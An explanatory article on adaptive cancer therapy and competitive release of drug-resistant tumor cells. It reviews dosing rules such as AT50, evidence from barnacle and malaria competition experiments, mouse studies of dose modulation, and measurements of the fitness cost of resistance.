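# Adaptive Cancer Therapy and the Competitive Release of Resistant Tumor Cells

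## Tumors as evolving populations and two ways of dosing them

In adaptive therapy, doctors change or pause the dose of a cancer drug according to how the tumor responds. They aim to keep the tumor at a size the patient can live with for as long as possible, rather than destroy it. Standard treatment for advanced cancer gives as much drug as the patient can tolerate until the disease grows again. Robert Gatenby, a radiologist at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa, Florida, proposed adaptive therapy with three colleagues in 2009. Researchers have since tried it in mice and in patients, most prominently in men with advanced prostate cancer.

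Adaptive therapy is based on the view that a tumor is an evolving population. Cancer cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA, and they pass these errors on when they divide. A clone is a group of cells that descend from one cell and share its heritable traits. A large tumor contains many clones, which may differ in how they respond to a drug. The drug kills sensitive cells or stops their growth, while resistant cells keep growing. If sensitive cells hold resistant ones back by competing with them for space and nutrients, then killing the sensitive cells lets the resistant ones expand, an effect that ecologists call competitive release. Doctors who accept this can choose between trying to remove every cancer cell (elimination) and keeping the tumor at or below a tolerable size (containment).

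### Resistant cells before the first dose

Resistant cells can arise before treatment begins. Suppose that one cell division in ten million produces a mutation that happens to protect against a given drug. A tumor that grows from one cell to a billion, without losing any, goes through about a billion divisions, which would produce about 100 separate resistant clones. A tumor of this size is not unusually large, filling about one cubic centimeter by the approximation used in *Clonal replacement and heterogeneity in breast tumors treated with neoadjuvant HER2-targeted therapy*.

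The number of resistant cells is higher than 100, because each clone keeps growing after it appears. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, derived a formula for the expected number:

X ≈ M × (u/s) × ln(M × s)

Here M is the number of cells in the tumor, u is the chance of a resistance mutation per division, and s is one minus the ratio of the death rate to the division rate. With no cell death, s equals 1, and the billion-cell tumor holds about 2,000 resistant cells. Real tumors do lose cells. Bozic and colleagues used scans of melanoma patients and an earlier estimate of how often melanoma cells divide to put the division rate at 0.14 per day and the death rate at 0.13. At these rates, a tumor needs about 14 divisions for every cell it gains. The extra divisions create more chances to mutate, and the formula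 gives about 25,000 resistant cells.

The mutation rate of one in ten million is a round number, but it is close to theirs, which is one in twenty million cell divisions. They used a rate of about one in a billion for each position in the DNA and assumed some 50 positions where a mutation can make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug (a drug aimed at one molecule the cancer depends on).

Under the same model, the chance that a tumor has no surviving resistant clone is e^(−M × u). For a billion cells and the round mutation rate, that is e^−100, or practically zero. For ten million cells it is e^−1, about 37 percent, but a tumor that size is too small to see on a scan. Bozic and colleagues set the detection limit at about 63 million cells, and at that size the chance of no resistant clone is about one in 500.

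The model assumes that resistant cells grow exactly as fast as the others before treatment and that lack of room never slows any of them. If resistance makes a cell grow more slowly, the true count is lower. Still, direct measurements suggest that the model's figures are not absurd. The mutation EGFR T790M makes lung tumors resistant to the first drugs that doctors used against EGFR, a protein that drives their growth. *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance*, a review, reports that very sensitive tests can find this mutation in untreated tumors at frequencies between 0.01 and 1 percent. Even the low end would mean about 100,000 resistant cells in a billion. The tests miss anything much rarer, so these frequencies describe the tumors with the most resistant cells, not the average tumor.

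Some cells survive drugs without any mutation, for example by making more of a protective protein that their genome already encodes, so this account does not explain all resistance.

### The maximum tolerated dose

Oncologists conventionally give the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose patients can take without unacceptable side effects. Phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people, establish this dose. Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues write in *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* (2023) that doctors then mostly keep to the schedule unless the drug proves too toxic or interferes with another treatment, or the tumor progresses.

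The reasoning goes back to experiments on mice with leukemia in the 1960s. Howard Skipper, Frank Schabel and William Wilcox compared a low daily dose of chemotherapy with a single high dose. The single dose shrank the cancer more and cured more mice, even though the daily schedule delivered more drug in total. They and others explained the result by proposing that a given dose kills a fixed fraction of the cells, however many there are. If each dose kills a fraction f, a tumor that starts with N cells has N × (1 − f)^k left after k doses, ignoring regrowth between doses.

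When f is 90 percent, one dose reduces a billion cells to 100 million, and nine doses reduce them to an average of one. When f is 99 percent, five doses reduce the expected number of survivors to 0.1, which gives about a 90 percent chance that no cells are left. *The pharmacologic basis of high dose chemotherapy with haematopoietic stem cell support* describes animal experiments in which the logarithm of the kill rose in proportion to the dose, so doubling a dose that spares one cell in ten would spare only one in a hundred. If the goal is zero survivors, toxicity is therefore the only reason to limit the dose.

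The law also explains why doctors keep treating after a tumor has vanished from the scans. A dose that cuts a tumor from a billion cells to 100 million and a dose that cuts it from ten cells to one both kill 90% of the cells, but only the first makes a visible difference.

This law fits solid tumors less well than it fits leukemia in mice. Most of the leukemia cells were dividing, and chemotherapy mainly kills dividing cells, so the fraction killed stayed constant. In a solid tumor, the dividing fraction changes as the tumor grows or shrinks. Larry Norton and Richard Simon revised the law in 1977 to allow for this, and concluded that doctors should treat a tumor most intensively when only a small remnant is left. Strobl and colleagues add that many targeted drugs reach their full effect below the highest dose patients can tolerate, so "more is better" may be false for these drugs.

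For resistant cells, f is close to zero. If the billion-cell tumor with its 25,000 resistant cells receives the five doses at 99 percent, the sensitive cells are almost certainly gone, but the 25,000 resistant cells remain. They are far too few to see, so the patient appears to be free of cancer. At Bozic and colleagues' growth rate of 1 percent per day, the resistant cells need about two years to become visible again, and the drug has no effect on them.

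Pre-existing resistance is, by itself, as good a reason for treating aggressively as for holding back. In the model just described, resistant cells grow at the same rate whether or not sensitive cells surround them, so killing the sensitive cells with the maximum tolerated dose does no harm and gives the patient two good years. James Goldie and Andrew Coldman, who put resistance mutations into a mathematical model of treatment in the 1980s, concluded that doctors should start as early and as aggressively as possible, before more mutations arise, and alternate rapidly between drugs if patients cannot take them together. The case for sparing sensitive cells also depends on those cells slowing the growth of resistant ones.

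### Gatenby's proposal and dose modulation

Gatenby, Silva and colleagues argued in *Adaptive Therapy* (2009) that resistance slows a cell's growth, because a cell that uses energy to break down a drug has less left for dividing. In an untreated tumor, the sensitive cells therefore outgrow the resistant ones and keep them rare. A treatment that kills as many cells as possible removes this restraint, and in their models it made the resistant population grow faster. They proposed replacing "treatment-for-cure" with "treatment-for-stability", in which doctors give enough drug to stop the tumor from growing but leave a substantial population of sensitive cells alive to suppress the resistant ones.

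Adaptive therapy gives up on cure from the start, so it makes sense only where cure is out of reach. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, list among the conditions for its success that resistant clones exist before treatment and that the maximum tolerated dose cannot eliminate them. Sensitive and resistant cells must also compete with each other.

The 2009 paper described a treatment that doctors would adjust continuously to keep the tumor population fixed. Researchers have put this into practice with two kinds of dosing rule. Dose modulation changes the size of the dose on a regular schedule, while dose skipping keeps the dose high and changes when the patient gets it.

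Enriquez-Navas, Kam and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting evolutionary principles to prolong tumor control in preclinical models*, wrote out a precise version of dose modulation for mice with human breast tumors. They used the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and measured each tumor twice a week by magnetic resonance imaging. The rule ran as follows:

- Start with 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is also the ceiling for any single dose.
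- If the tumor has shrunk by 20 percent or more since the last measurement, halve the dose.
- If it has grown by 20 percent or more, raise the dose by half.
- If the change is smaller than that, repeat the dose.
- If the tumor is below 150 cubic millimeters, give nothing until it grows again.

Suppose a tumor measures 300 cubic millimeters when treatment starts at a dose of 20. By the next measurement it has shrunk 23 percent, to 230, so the dose drops to 10. It then measures 220, too small a change to alter the dose. A fall to 170 lowers the dose to 5, and a rebound to 210 raises it to 7.5. Halving a dose and then raising it by half leaves it at three quarters of its original level, so a tumor that alternately shrinks and grows receives less and less drug.

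They also tested a form of dose skipping in mice. A mouse received a fixed dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram if its tumor had grown by at least 25 percent over the last two measurements, and no dose if the tumor had held steady or shrunk. Because this rule depends only on recent change, a tumor that grew by a quarter, received a dose and then stayed at its new size would get no more drug, and over time it could grow in steps.

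Dose skipping and dose modulation both adjust treatment to the tumor's response, unlike intermittent therapy, which gives every patient breaks at fixed times. As of 2023, only dose skipping had been used in patients, according to West, Kim and colleagues in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*. Dose modulation requires frequent treatment and measurement, which are easier to arrange in mice than in people. The version of dose skipping used in the clinic depends on some features of prostate cancer.

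### Prostate cancer and the AT50 rule

Most prostate cancer cells depend on androgens, the male sex hormones, mainly testosterone. The first treatment for prostate cancer that has spread is therefore androgen deprivation, which lowers testosterone, usually with drugs that stop the testicles from producing it and much less often by removing them. Doctors call the disease castration-sensitive while this treatment works. In nearly all men with metastatic disease, the treatment eventually stops working, and the cancer grows even though blood testosterone stays very low. Doctors then call the disease castration-resistant.

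The term "castrate-resistant" is a little misleading, because many of the cells still need androgen and get it from another source. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, divide the cells of such a tumor into three types. Some make their own testosterone using the enzyme CYP17A1, some depend on testosterone made by neighboring cells, and some don't need androgen. The drug abiraterone blocks CYP17A1, which hurts the producers directly and the dependent cells indirectly. The androgen-independent cells are resistant to abiraterone.

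Prostate cancer also has a convenient marker, a protein called prostate-specific antigen, or PSA, that prostate cells release into the blood. A cheap PSA test shows roughly whether the tumor is growing or shrinking. The test is indirect, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relation between PSA and the number of cancer cells is unknown. Their model assumes that every cell produces the same amount. Doctors therefore distinguish two kinds of progression. PSA progression is a rise in the marker by an agreed margin. Radiographic progression, which usually comes months later, is growth or new tumors on a CT or bone scan, judged by agreed criteria. Time to progression, the usual measure of how well these treatments work, can refer to either.

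Under the Moffitt group's dose-skipping rule, called AT50, patients stop the drug when their PSA has fallen to half its starting value and restart it when PSA returns to the starting value. In the protocol Zhang and colleagues describe, patients took the standard 1,000 milligrams of abiraterone a day with prednisone, a steroid, and had a blood test every four weeks. Only men whose PSA had fallen by at least half on abiraterone could join.

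A hypothetical patient has a PSA of 40 nanograms per milliliter before he starts abiraterone. His PSA falls to 27 at week 4 and 17 at week 8, which is less than half the starting value, so he stops taking the drug. Without it, his PSA climbs to 21 at week 12, 27 at week 16 and 34 at week 20. At week 24 it reaches 42, above the starting value, and he goes back on the full dose. This completes the first cycle, in which he took abiraterone for 8 of 24 weeks. The thresholds for the next cycle are again 20 and 40, because the rule always uses the PSA from before the first treatment. Since PSA is tested only every four weeks, it will usually overshoot both thresholds a little.

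This protocol stops and restarts only abiraterone. Men who have not had surgical castration stay on testosterone-suppressing drugs throughout, so androgen deprivation continues during breaks from abiraterone.

During each break, the sensitive cells should recover and crowd the resistant ones. Zhang and colleagues expected this to work only temporarily. In their simulations of patients who already had resistant cells at the start, the resistant population grew slightly with each cycle until treatment failed, though later than it would have under continuous dosing.

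AT50 also lets PSA rise on purpose, which makes it harder to tell when treatment has failed. The protocol therefore followed patients until scans showed progression, or their general condition worsened, while they were taking abiraterone. A man whose scans showed growth during a break went back on the drug and could return to the cycles if his tumors responded.

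## How killing sensitive cells frees resistant ones

Pausing a drug, as in the AT50 rule, delays resistance only if sensitive cells hold resistant ones back. Ecologists test whether one competitor holds back another by removing the first and watching the second. Joseph Connell did this with barnacles in a study published in 1961. Biologists later did it with malaria parasites in mice, using a drug to remove one competitor.

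### Barnacles on a Scottish shore

Connell worked on the Isle of Cumbrae in Scotland, where adult *Chthamalus* barnacles formed a band high on the shore and adult *Balanus* barnacles covered the rocks below. Young *Chthamalus* settled in the lower band too, but few survived there. Connell chose patches in the lower band where *Chthamalus* had settled, including some on stones he had moved down the shore. He removed the *Balanus* around the *Chthamalus* in one half of each patch and left the other half alone.

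*Chthamalus* generally survived much better in the cleared halves. In the untouched halves, the faster-growing *Balanus* smothered it, crushed it or pried it off the rock. *Chthamalus* could therefore live lower on the shore than it usually did, but *Balanus* kept it out.

*Balanus* does not spread upward in the same way when *Chthamalus* is missing, because heat and drying kill it high on the shore. Removing a competitor helps the survivor only if competition was limiting it. If resistant cells in a tumor grow slowly for another reason, such as a blood supply that would stay poor even without their sensitive neighbors, killing those neighbors will not speed them up.

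### Drug treatment of mixed malaria infections

In *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment* (2004), de Roode, Culleton and colleagues studied two strains of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a rodent malaria parasite, in mice. The drug pyrimethamine killed one strain but not the other. The researchers injected ten mice with a million resistant parasites and another ten with a million of each strain. Five mice from each set then got pyrimethamine within three hours and again on each of the next three days, while the other five got no drug. The researchers used DNA tests to count the two strains separately.

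In the untreated mice, the resistant strain was far less numerous during the first wave of infection when it shared a mouse with the sensitive strain than when it was alone. In the treated mice, the drug wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then reached the same numbers in mixed infections as it did alone. The comparison shows that the sensitive strain was suppressing the resistant one and that the drug ended the suppression.

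After the first wave, which lasted about 12 days, the pattern in the untreated mice reversed. The resistant strain became more numerous in mixed infections than in single ones, peaking around day 21. To test whether this late peak helped it spread, the researchers let mosquitoes feed on another 18 untreated mice on days 7, 14 and 21. The resistant strain still infected far fewer mosquitoes from mixed infections than from single ones.

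*Enhanced Transmission of Drug-Resistant Parasites to Mosquitoes following Drug Treatment* (Bell, Huijben and colleagues, 2012) examined resistant parasites that started out rare, which is closer to the situation in an untreated tumor. It found that sensitive parasites could stop the rare resistant ones from reaching mosquitoes at all, and that drug treatment ended this suppression. Wargo and colleagues also observed competitive release in rodents, according to a summary in *Quantification of multiple infections of Plasmodium falciparum in vitro*. In their experiment, treatment increased both the resistant parasites circulating in the blood and the forms that mosquitoes pick up.

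Adaptive therapy also depends on whether lighter treatment causes less competitive release than heavy treatment. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* reports a test of this in mice, using artesunate, one of the main modern malaria drugs. The parasites here were only partly resistant, meaning the drug took longer to clear them. They reached their highest densities in the mice that got the strongest treatment, and the difference was especially large for the forms that infect mosquitoes.

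In the experiments reported in *The impact of within-host ecology on the fitness of a drug-resistant parasite*, pyrimethamine treatment expanded the resistant population within a mouse by up to 500-fold, depending on conditions in the mouse, and made transmission of resistance at least 100 times as likely. The effect lasted long after treatment, although the drug has a half-life of only hours in mice. The researchers explained that treatment had made the sensitive parasites rare, so the resistant majority now suppressed them. They suggested that more intermittent dosing might prevent this reversal while still containing the infection.

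The 500-fold figure is an upper limit, and typical gains may be much smaller. *Within-host competition can delay evolution of drug resistance in malaria* describes simulations in which resistant parasites usually gained very little from treatment. Where malaria transmission was low, the gain was below one parasite per microliter of blood in 77 percent of treated mixed infections and above 100 in about 9 percent. Where transmission was high, the figures were 97 percent and about 1 percent.

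Killing the sensitive strain also had a benefit in de Roode and colleagues' mice. That strain was the more harmful of the two, and the mice lost less weight and became less anemic when the drug cleared it. The researchers therefore argued for using drugs judiciously rather than withholding them.

### The steps in a tumor

Before treatment, sensitive and resistant cells compete for space and for oxygen and glucose from the same blood vessels. Where supplies run short, cells divide less often and some die. Resistant cells are a tiny minority, so nearly all their competition comes from sensitive cells.

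A drug at the maximum tolerated dose kills most of the sensitive cells. The surviving cells can use the oxygen and glucose that the dead cells would have used, and they gain space as the body clears the dead cells away. Resistant cells that were barely replacing themselves can now divide more often or die less often, so their numbers grow faster than they did before treatment. This is called competitive release. If the drug is stopped at this point, the few remaining sensitive cells may be unable to recover, because the resistant cells now crowd them.

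How much this matters depends on how strongly the sensitive cells were slowing the resistant ones. In the earlier example of a billion-cell tumor, the 25,000 resistant cells grew at 1 percent per day once treatment had killed the sensitive cells, and became visible after about two years. If crowding by sensitive cells had held their growth to 0.2 percent per day, they would have needed almost 11 years to reach the same number. At 0.8 percent per day, they would have needed about 2.7 years, so sparing the sensitive cells would have gained the patient little.

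The comparison assumes that the patient can tolerate the sensitive cells in the meantime. A small tumor may have so much spare room that its cells hardly compete, and keeping sensitive cells alive would then do little to suppress resistant ones.

*Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a primer for clinicians published in 2026, attributes the suppression of resistant cells to the extra energy that resistance requires, as Gatenby's group did. This handicap would strengthen the suppression, but competition can suppress resistant cells without it. A resistant cell that is as fit as its neighbors still needs space and glucose, and little of either is available in a full tumor.

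### Selection and new mutations

Resistant cells can take over a tumor without competitive release. In the example, one cell in 40,000 is resistant before treatment. If the drug kills every sensitive cell, all of the remaining cells are resistant, even if their number has not changed. This is selection among cells that already existed. Biopsies before and after treatment would show a large rise in the proportion of resistant cells, but not whether those cells had started to grow faster.

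To detect release, researchers must count resistant cells, not just measure their share of the tumor, and compare their growth with and without sensitive neighbors. De Roode and colleagues could make this comparison because they infected some mice with only the resistant strain. Nobody can do the same in a patient, whose tumor already contains both sensitive and resistant cells.

Resistance can also arise during treatment. Wu and colleagues distinguish resistant clones already present at low frequency from those that emerge during treatment, possibly through changes the drug induces. They add that treatment may help a tumor recur in ways unrelated to competition between its cells, for example by altering its blood vessels.

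These effects call for different treatments. Competitive release, unlike selection alone, gives doctors a reason to spare sensitive cells. The risk of new resistance mutations is a reason to kill sensitive cells quickly, as Goldie and Coldman argued.

By a rough calculation using the earlier division and mutation rates, a tumor held at a billion cells would produce about 14 new resistant cells per day, and most of their lineages would die out by chance. The 25,000 resistant cells already there would add about 50 per day at the slowed growth rate of 0.2 percent, or about 250 at 1 percent. In this tumor, suppressing the existing resistant cells matters more than preventing new ones. In a tumor that has no resistant cells yet, keeping a large sensitive population alive could create the resistance that adaptive therapy is supposed to delay.

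### Adaptive dosing in mice

Gatenby and colleagues tested their proposal on mice with human ovarian tumors, using the chemotherapy drug carboplatin. They measured each tumor every three days and adjusted the dose in steps of 10 milligrams per kilogram, starting from 50. This adaptive schedule controlled the tumors better than the standard carboplatin schedule. After seven doses that fell from 50 to 20, nine doses of 10 were enough to keep the tumors stable. David Gorski, a breast cancer surgeon, described the experiment in Science-Based Medicine's *Applying evolutionary principles to cancer treatment*.

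The researchers had no earlier data to base their dosing rule on and called it "a shot in the dark". Gorski thought the frequent measurements would make such a regimen hard to use in people, but suggested it might suit cancers with a reliable blood marker, such as PSA for prostate cancer.

Enriquez-Navas and colleagues tested paclitaxel in mice injected with one of two human breast cancer cell lines: MDA-MB-231, which is aggressive, or MCF7, which grows more slowly and depends on estrogen. Treatment began when the tumors reached 250 to 300 cubic millimeters. Some mice got no drug, and others got a standard course of 20 milligrams per kilogram twice a week for two and a half weeks. The rest got adaptive treatment, either by dose modulation or by dose skipping. The researchers counted a tumor volume of 1,000 cubic millimeters as lethal and compared how long the mice stayed below it.

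Half of the untreated mice with MDA-MB-231 tumors had passed this limit by about day 76 after the injection. The standard course delayed the median to about day 109, but the difference was not statistically significant. With dose modulation, only 2 of 12 mice passed the limit during the 155-day experiment. Among the mice with MCF7 tumors, only one on dose modulation passed the limit, while every mouse in the other groups did.

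The standard course, however, ended after two and a half weeks, while adaptive treatment could continue for as long as necessary. The mice on dose modulation received more paclitaxel in total than those on the standard course. Their tumors may have stayed small because treatment lasted longer, and no group stayed on the full dose for the whole period for comparison.

*Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model* (Seyedi, Teo and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptive and maximum-dose treatment in mice. The researchers grew tumors from MCF7 cells that they had made resistant to two common breast cancer drugs, fulvestrant and palbociclib, and treated the tumors with the chemotherapy drugs gemcitabine and capecitabine. Of the 70 mice, 4 got no drug and the rest were split into 11 groups of 6. Three groups stayed on what the researchers considered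 the maximum tolerated dose of one or both drugs. The other eight got adaptive treatment, either by dose modulation or by an on-off rule like AT50. The adaptive groups that got both drugs received them either together or in alternation.

Seyedi and colleagues compared survival using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.22 means that mice in one group died at 22 percent of the comparison group's rate. If the 95 percent confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The table gives their results for capecitabine and for the two drugs combined. In the two-drug comparisons, the maximum-dose group also received both drugs.

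| Adaptive schedule | Hazard ratio against maximum dose (95% interval) | Hazard ratio against no treatment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Capecitabine, dose modulation | 0.22 (0.043–1.1) | 0.24 (0.042–1.4) |
| Capecitabine, on-off | 0.78 (0.24–2.6) | 0.96 (0.25–3.7) |
| Alternating drugs, dose modulation | 0.11 (0.024–0.55) | 0.20 (0.038–1.09) |
| Alternating drugs, on-off | 0.07 (0.013–0.42) | 0.13 (0.02–0.84) |
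| Both drugs together, dose modulation | 0.22 (0.05–0.94) | 0.34 (0.07–1.6) |
| Both drugs together, on-off | 0.34 (0.07–1.6) | 0.73 (0.17–3.0) |

With gemcitabine alone, none of the schedules differed significantly in survival.

Mice on full doses of both drugs died at 1.9 times the rate of untreated mice, although with so few animals this could be chance. Seyedi and colleagues concluded that the combination was probably above what the mice could tolerate, and that much of the apparent advantage of the two-drug adaptive schedules over the maximum dose came from this toxicity.

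The comparison with untreated mice avoids the problem, but the interval excludes 1 for only one schedule in that column, and the untreated group had only four mice. Mice that got more drug per day also tended to die sooner. Either competitive release or drug toxicity would produce this pattern.

### Dose modulation and dose skipping

In Enriquez-Navas and colleagues' experiments, mice with MDA-MB-231 tumors reached the lethal volume at a median of 109 days with dose skipping, almost exactly the same as with standard treatment. Without treatment, these tumors doubled in about 20 days, and the researchers reported that the tumors often grew out of control during even a single skipped dose. Dose modulation gave the mice some drug at nearly every treatment until the tumor was small. It also started at a higher dose, 20 milligrams per kilogram instead of 15, so the two schedules differed in more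 than their timing.

Enriquez-Navas and colleagues concluded that adaptive therapy has two phases. Doctors first have to stop the tumor's growth with intensive, regular treatment, and can reduce the dose only once the tumor is under control. Mice received a higher total dose in the first phase than in the standard course, but over a longer time.

In Seyedi and colleagues' capecitabine groups, dose modulation also appeared to work better than the on-off rule, with a hazard ratio of 0.26, but the interval ran from 0.049 to 1.4. When the drugs alternated, the on-off rule did at least as well as dose modulation. The two studies had quite different rules for skipping doses. Enriquez-Navas and colleagues withheld the drug unless a tumor had grown by a quarter, while Seyedi and colleagues kept giving the full dose until the tumor had shrunk to half its starting size.

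Some tumors never shrank enough for the on-off rule to start a break. Three of the six mice that got both drugs together under this rule never had a break, so they received the same treatment as the maximum-dose group. Results from such mice are not evidence about whether breaks help.

Both studies used tumors that grow within weeks in mice. Seyedi and colleagues note that on-off schedules generally fail in fast-growing tumors because control is lost during the break, which is why researchers have tried them in slower-growing cancers, such as prostate cancer.

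### Evidence about the resistant cells

The mouse studies measured tumor size and survival. None of them tracked the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells during treatment, so they did not observe competitive release directly. Gatenby and colleagues used their models to infer what the resistant cells were doing. Enriquez-Navas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not clearly determine how the two populations had changed.

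They did have some indirect evidence of resistance. In two mice whose tumors grew back after the standard course, a second course had no effect, so the first had evidently left a resistant tumor behind. But selection would explain this even if sensitive cells had never slowed the growth of the resistant ones.

Seyedi and colleagues came closer to measuring resistance. They grew cells in dishes from the tumors of some of the mice that had died, then tested how much drug it took to halve the number of living cells. Cells from mice on the maximum dose tended to need more drug than cells from mice on adaptive schedules. But the researchers had only one to three cell lines for each schedule, and the link between a mouse's average daily dose and its tumor's resistance was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. A few tumors from mice that had received no drug were also resistant.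 Because the researchers tested the cells only after the mice died, they could not tell when resistance had spread or whether sensitive cells had delayed it.

Competition alone has difficulty explaining some of the best outcomes. If sensitive cells are holding resistant ones back, the sensitive cells should grow when the drug stops, and the tumor should return. In Enriquez-Navas and colleagues' first experiments with MDA-MB-231, six of the seven tumors on dose modulation became small enough to stop treatment, and they stayed small for a long time. In Seyedi and colleagues' study, 27 of the 48 mice on adaptive schedules reached the point where treatment stopped. In 20 of these, the tumor stayed stable or kept shrinking, as measured by the light from the cancer cells, which was also used to guide treatment.

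Enriquez-Navas and colleagues suspected that the blood vessels were responsible. Scans showed better blood flow in the tumors on dose modulation, which could have carried more of each dose to the cancer cells and so reduced the dose needed. They also considered that repeated chemotherapy might have favored slower-growing cells. Seyedi and colleagues suggested that small, scattered groups of cancer cells may have trouble regrowing, or that neutrophils, a type of immune cell their mice still had, helped control them. Three of their four untreated tumors also stayed fairly stable, so treatment may not explain the stability in every case.

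The mouse studies therefore give some evidence that dose modulation can control tumors, but much less that it works because sensitive cells suppress resistant ones. Testing that explanation requires counting resistant cells repeatedly under different treatment schedules, as in the malaria experiments. Researchers have begun to track resistant populations through tumor DNA in the blood, as in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues, 2025).

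## What drug resistance costs a cancer cell

Gatenby's group expected resistance to slow a cell's growth when no drug is present. Biologists call this handicap the cost of resistance. If sensitive cells grow at a rate g_S without the drug and resistant cells at a rate g_R, the cost in growth is:

c = 1 − g_R / g_S

A cost of zero means that both types grow equally fast. A negative cost means that resistant cells grow faster even without the drug.

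Suppose that sensitive cells grow by 1 percent per day and that a treatment break lasts 16 weeks, as it did for the hypothetical patient under the AT50 rule. If resistance reduces a cell's growth rate by one third, the ratio of resistant to sensitive cells falls by 31 percent during the break. If it reduces the growth rate by 2 percent, the ratio falls by only about 2 percent. The number of resistant cells rises in both cases, and roughly doubles even with the larger reduction. Competition from sensitive cells is also needed to hold that number down, and in some models it is enough to make containment work without any cost of resistance.

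### Efflux pumps

Drug resistance could slow a cancer cell's division when it depends on efflux pumps, proteins in the cell membrane that push drugs out of the cell. Healthy kidney and gut cells use these pumps against toxins. A cancer cell that makes a lot of one pump, such as P-glycoprotein, can survive many different drugs. *Adaptive cancer therapy* (Valcz, Gatenby and colleagues, 2025) reports that most pumps use about two molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each drug molecule they expel. A cell short of nutrients has to take this fuel from less urgent work, such as dividing.

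Valcz and colleagues argue that the pumps keep running during treatment breaks, so they continue to use the cell's energy. But a pump presumably uses less energy when it has no drug to expel, so most of the energy the cell uses on pumps would then go to making and maintaining the protein.

In 2012, Silva and colleagues tried to make resistant cells use more energy by giving their pumps something else to expel. They combined verapamil, a heart drug that P-glycoprotein pushes out, with 2-deoxyglucose, a form of glucose that cells cannot use as fuel. According to Valcz and colleagues, the combination reduced the ability of cells resistant to the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin to multiply in culture. In simulations based on these results, adaptive therapy delayed progression two to three times as long as the maximum tolerated dose. With verapamil and 2-deoxyglucose added, the gain was four- to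 tenfold, depending on how many cells were resistant. But verapamil needs a concentration of about 10 micromolar in culture, and clinical trials have reached at most 0.5 micromolar.

Cells can also acquire pumps quickly. In one experiment, a low dose of the drug vincristine raised the share of leukemia cells with a pump called MRP1 from about 2 percent to 30 to 40 percent within two days. Cells can also pass pumps to their neighbors in small membrane-bound packets. A cell that loses its pumps during a break in treatment no longer uses energy on them, but the drug can kill it when treatment resumes unless it rebuilds them in time.

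### Growing the cells apart and together

The simplest way to measure how much resistance disadvantages a cell is to grow resistant and sensitive cells in separate dishes without the drug and compare their growth rates. This can give the wrong answer, because the two types live side by side in a tumor. They may grow equally fast when each has plenty of food but at very different rates when they share it, and either type may change its surroundings in ways that help or harm the other.

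Researchers therefore also grow the types together, usually with a different fluorescent label on each, and count both over time. If a mixture starts with S₀ sensitive and R₀ resistant cells, and each type grows exponentially, then after a time t:

ln(S/R) = ln(S₀/R₀) + (g_S − g_R) × t

When the natural logarithm of the ratio of resistant to sensitive cells is plotted against time, the result is a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. The researchers repeat the experiment with different starting mixtures. If the slope is always the same, a type's advantage does not depend on how common it is. If the slope varies with the mixture, growth is frequency-dependent, and no single number describes the cost of resistance. Mixtures with few resistant cells matter most for adaptive therapy, because most tumors suited to the treatment start out that way.

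### Platinum-resistant ovarian cancer

Hockings and colleagues used mixtures to study the most common type of ovarian cancer. Doctors treat it repeatedly with the platinum drugs cisplatin and carboplatin, which work less well after each relapse. The researchers grew two human cell lines in cisplatin for months to get resistant versions of both. They made a carboplatin-resistant version of one line in the same way, and another from a mouse tumor that had grown back after carboplatin treatment.

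In ordinary culture medium, which contains 10 percent serum, cisplatin-resistant cells from the first line outgrew their sensitive ancestors at every starting ratio, so resistance showed no visible disadvantage. When the researchers cut the serum to 0.5 percent, the sensitive cells outgrew the resistant ones by 0.08 doublings per day, again at every starting ratio. At that rate, the ratio of sensitive to resistant cells doubles every 12.5 days.

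In low serum, resistant cells grew more slowly alongside sensitive cells than alone, and more of them died as the share of sensitive cells rose. Resistant cells had no such effect on sensitive ones. Culture medium from sensitive cells did not slow the resistant cells, so a shortage of resources is a more likely explanation than a harmful secretion.

Both carboplatin-resistant versions also did worse alongside sensitive cells in low serum. In the pair from the second cell line, competition hurt whichever type was scarcer. Hockings and colleagues report a fitness disadvantage in all their resistant lines, but a disadvantage that affects the scarcer type is not specific to resistance. It could still help contain resistant cells while they are rare.

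A one-day dose of cisplatin temporarily reversed the sensitive cells' advantage in low serum. Their share fell within 5 to 12 days, and fell further at higher doses, before they began to outgrow the resistant cells again. In untreated mice, every tumor grown from a mixture of sensitive and cisplatin-resistant cells had a larger share of sensitive cells after 12 weeks than at the start.

The researchers then tested adaptive therapy in mice with tumors made from sensitive cells, carboplatin-resistant cells, or a four-to-one mix of sensitive and resistant cells. Standard treatment was three doses of carboplatin, four days apart. Adaptive treatment began with the same dose and continued weekly, and each later dose depended on the change in tumor size. The table gives the results, with survival counted from the injection of the cancer cells.

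| Cells injected | Median survival, standard treatment | Adaptive treatment | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensitive | 18.75 weeks | Too few deaths to give a median | 0.01 |
| 80% sensitive, 20% resistant | 11.25 weeks | Too few deaths to give a median | 0.06 |
| All resistant | 5.75 weeks | Longer survival, but every tumor progressed | 0.04 |

Each standard group had only two mice, and each adaptive group had three to five. Because adaptive treatment continued beyond three doses, the mice receiving it also got more carboplatin in total, though not more per day. Hockings and colleagues acknowledge that the extra drug could explain the longer survival. The clearest benefit came in tumors grown from sensitive cells alone, which had few resistant cells to suppress.

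In the mixed tumors, the resistant cells carried a gene that made them emit light, so the researchers could track them in living mice. Two mice on adaptive treatment developed large tumors, one after 4 weeks and the other after 13.5 weeks. In both mice, the light had risen from its lowest point. Resistant cells dominated the first mouse's tumor.

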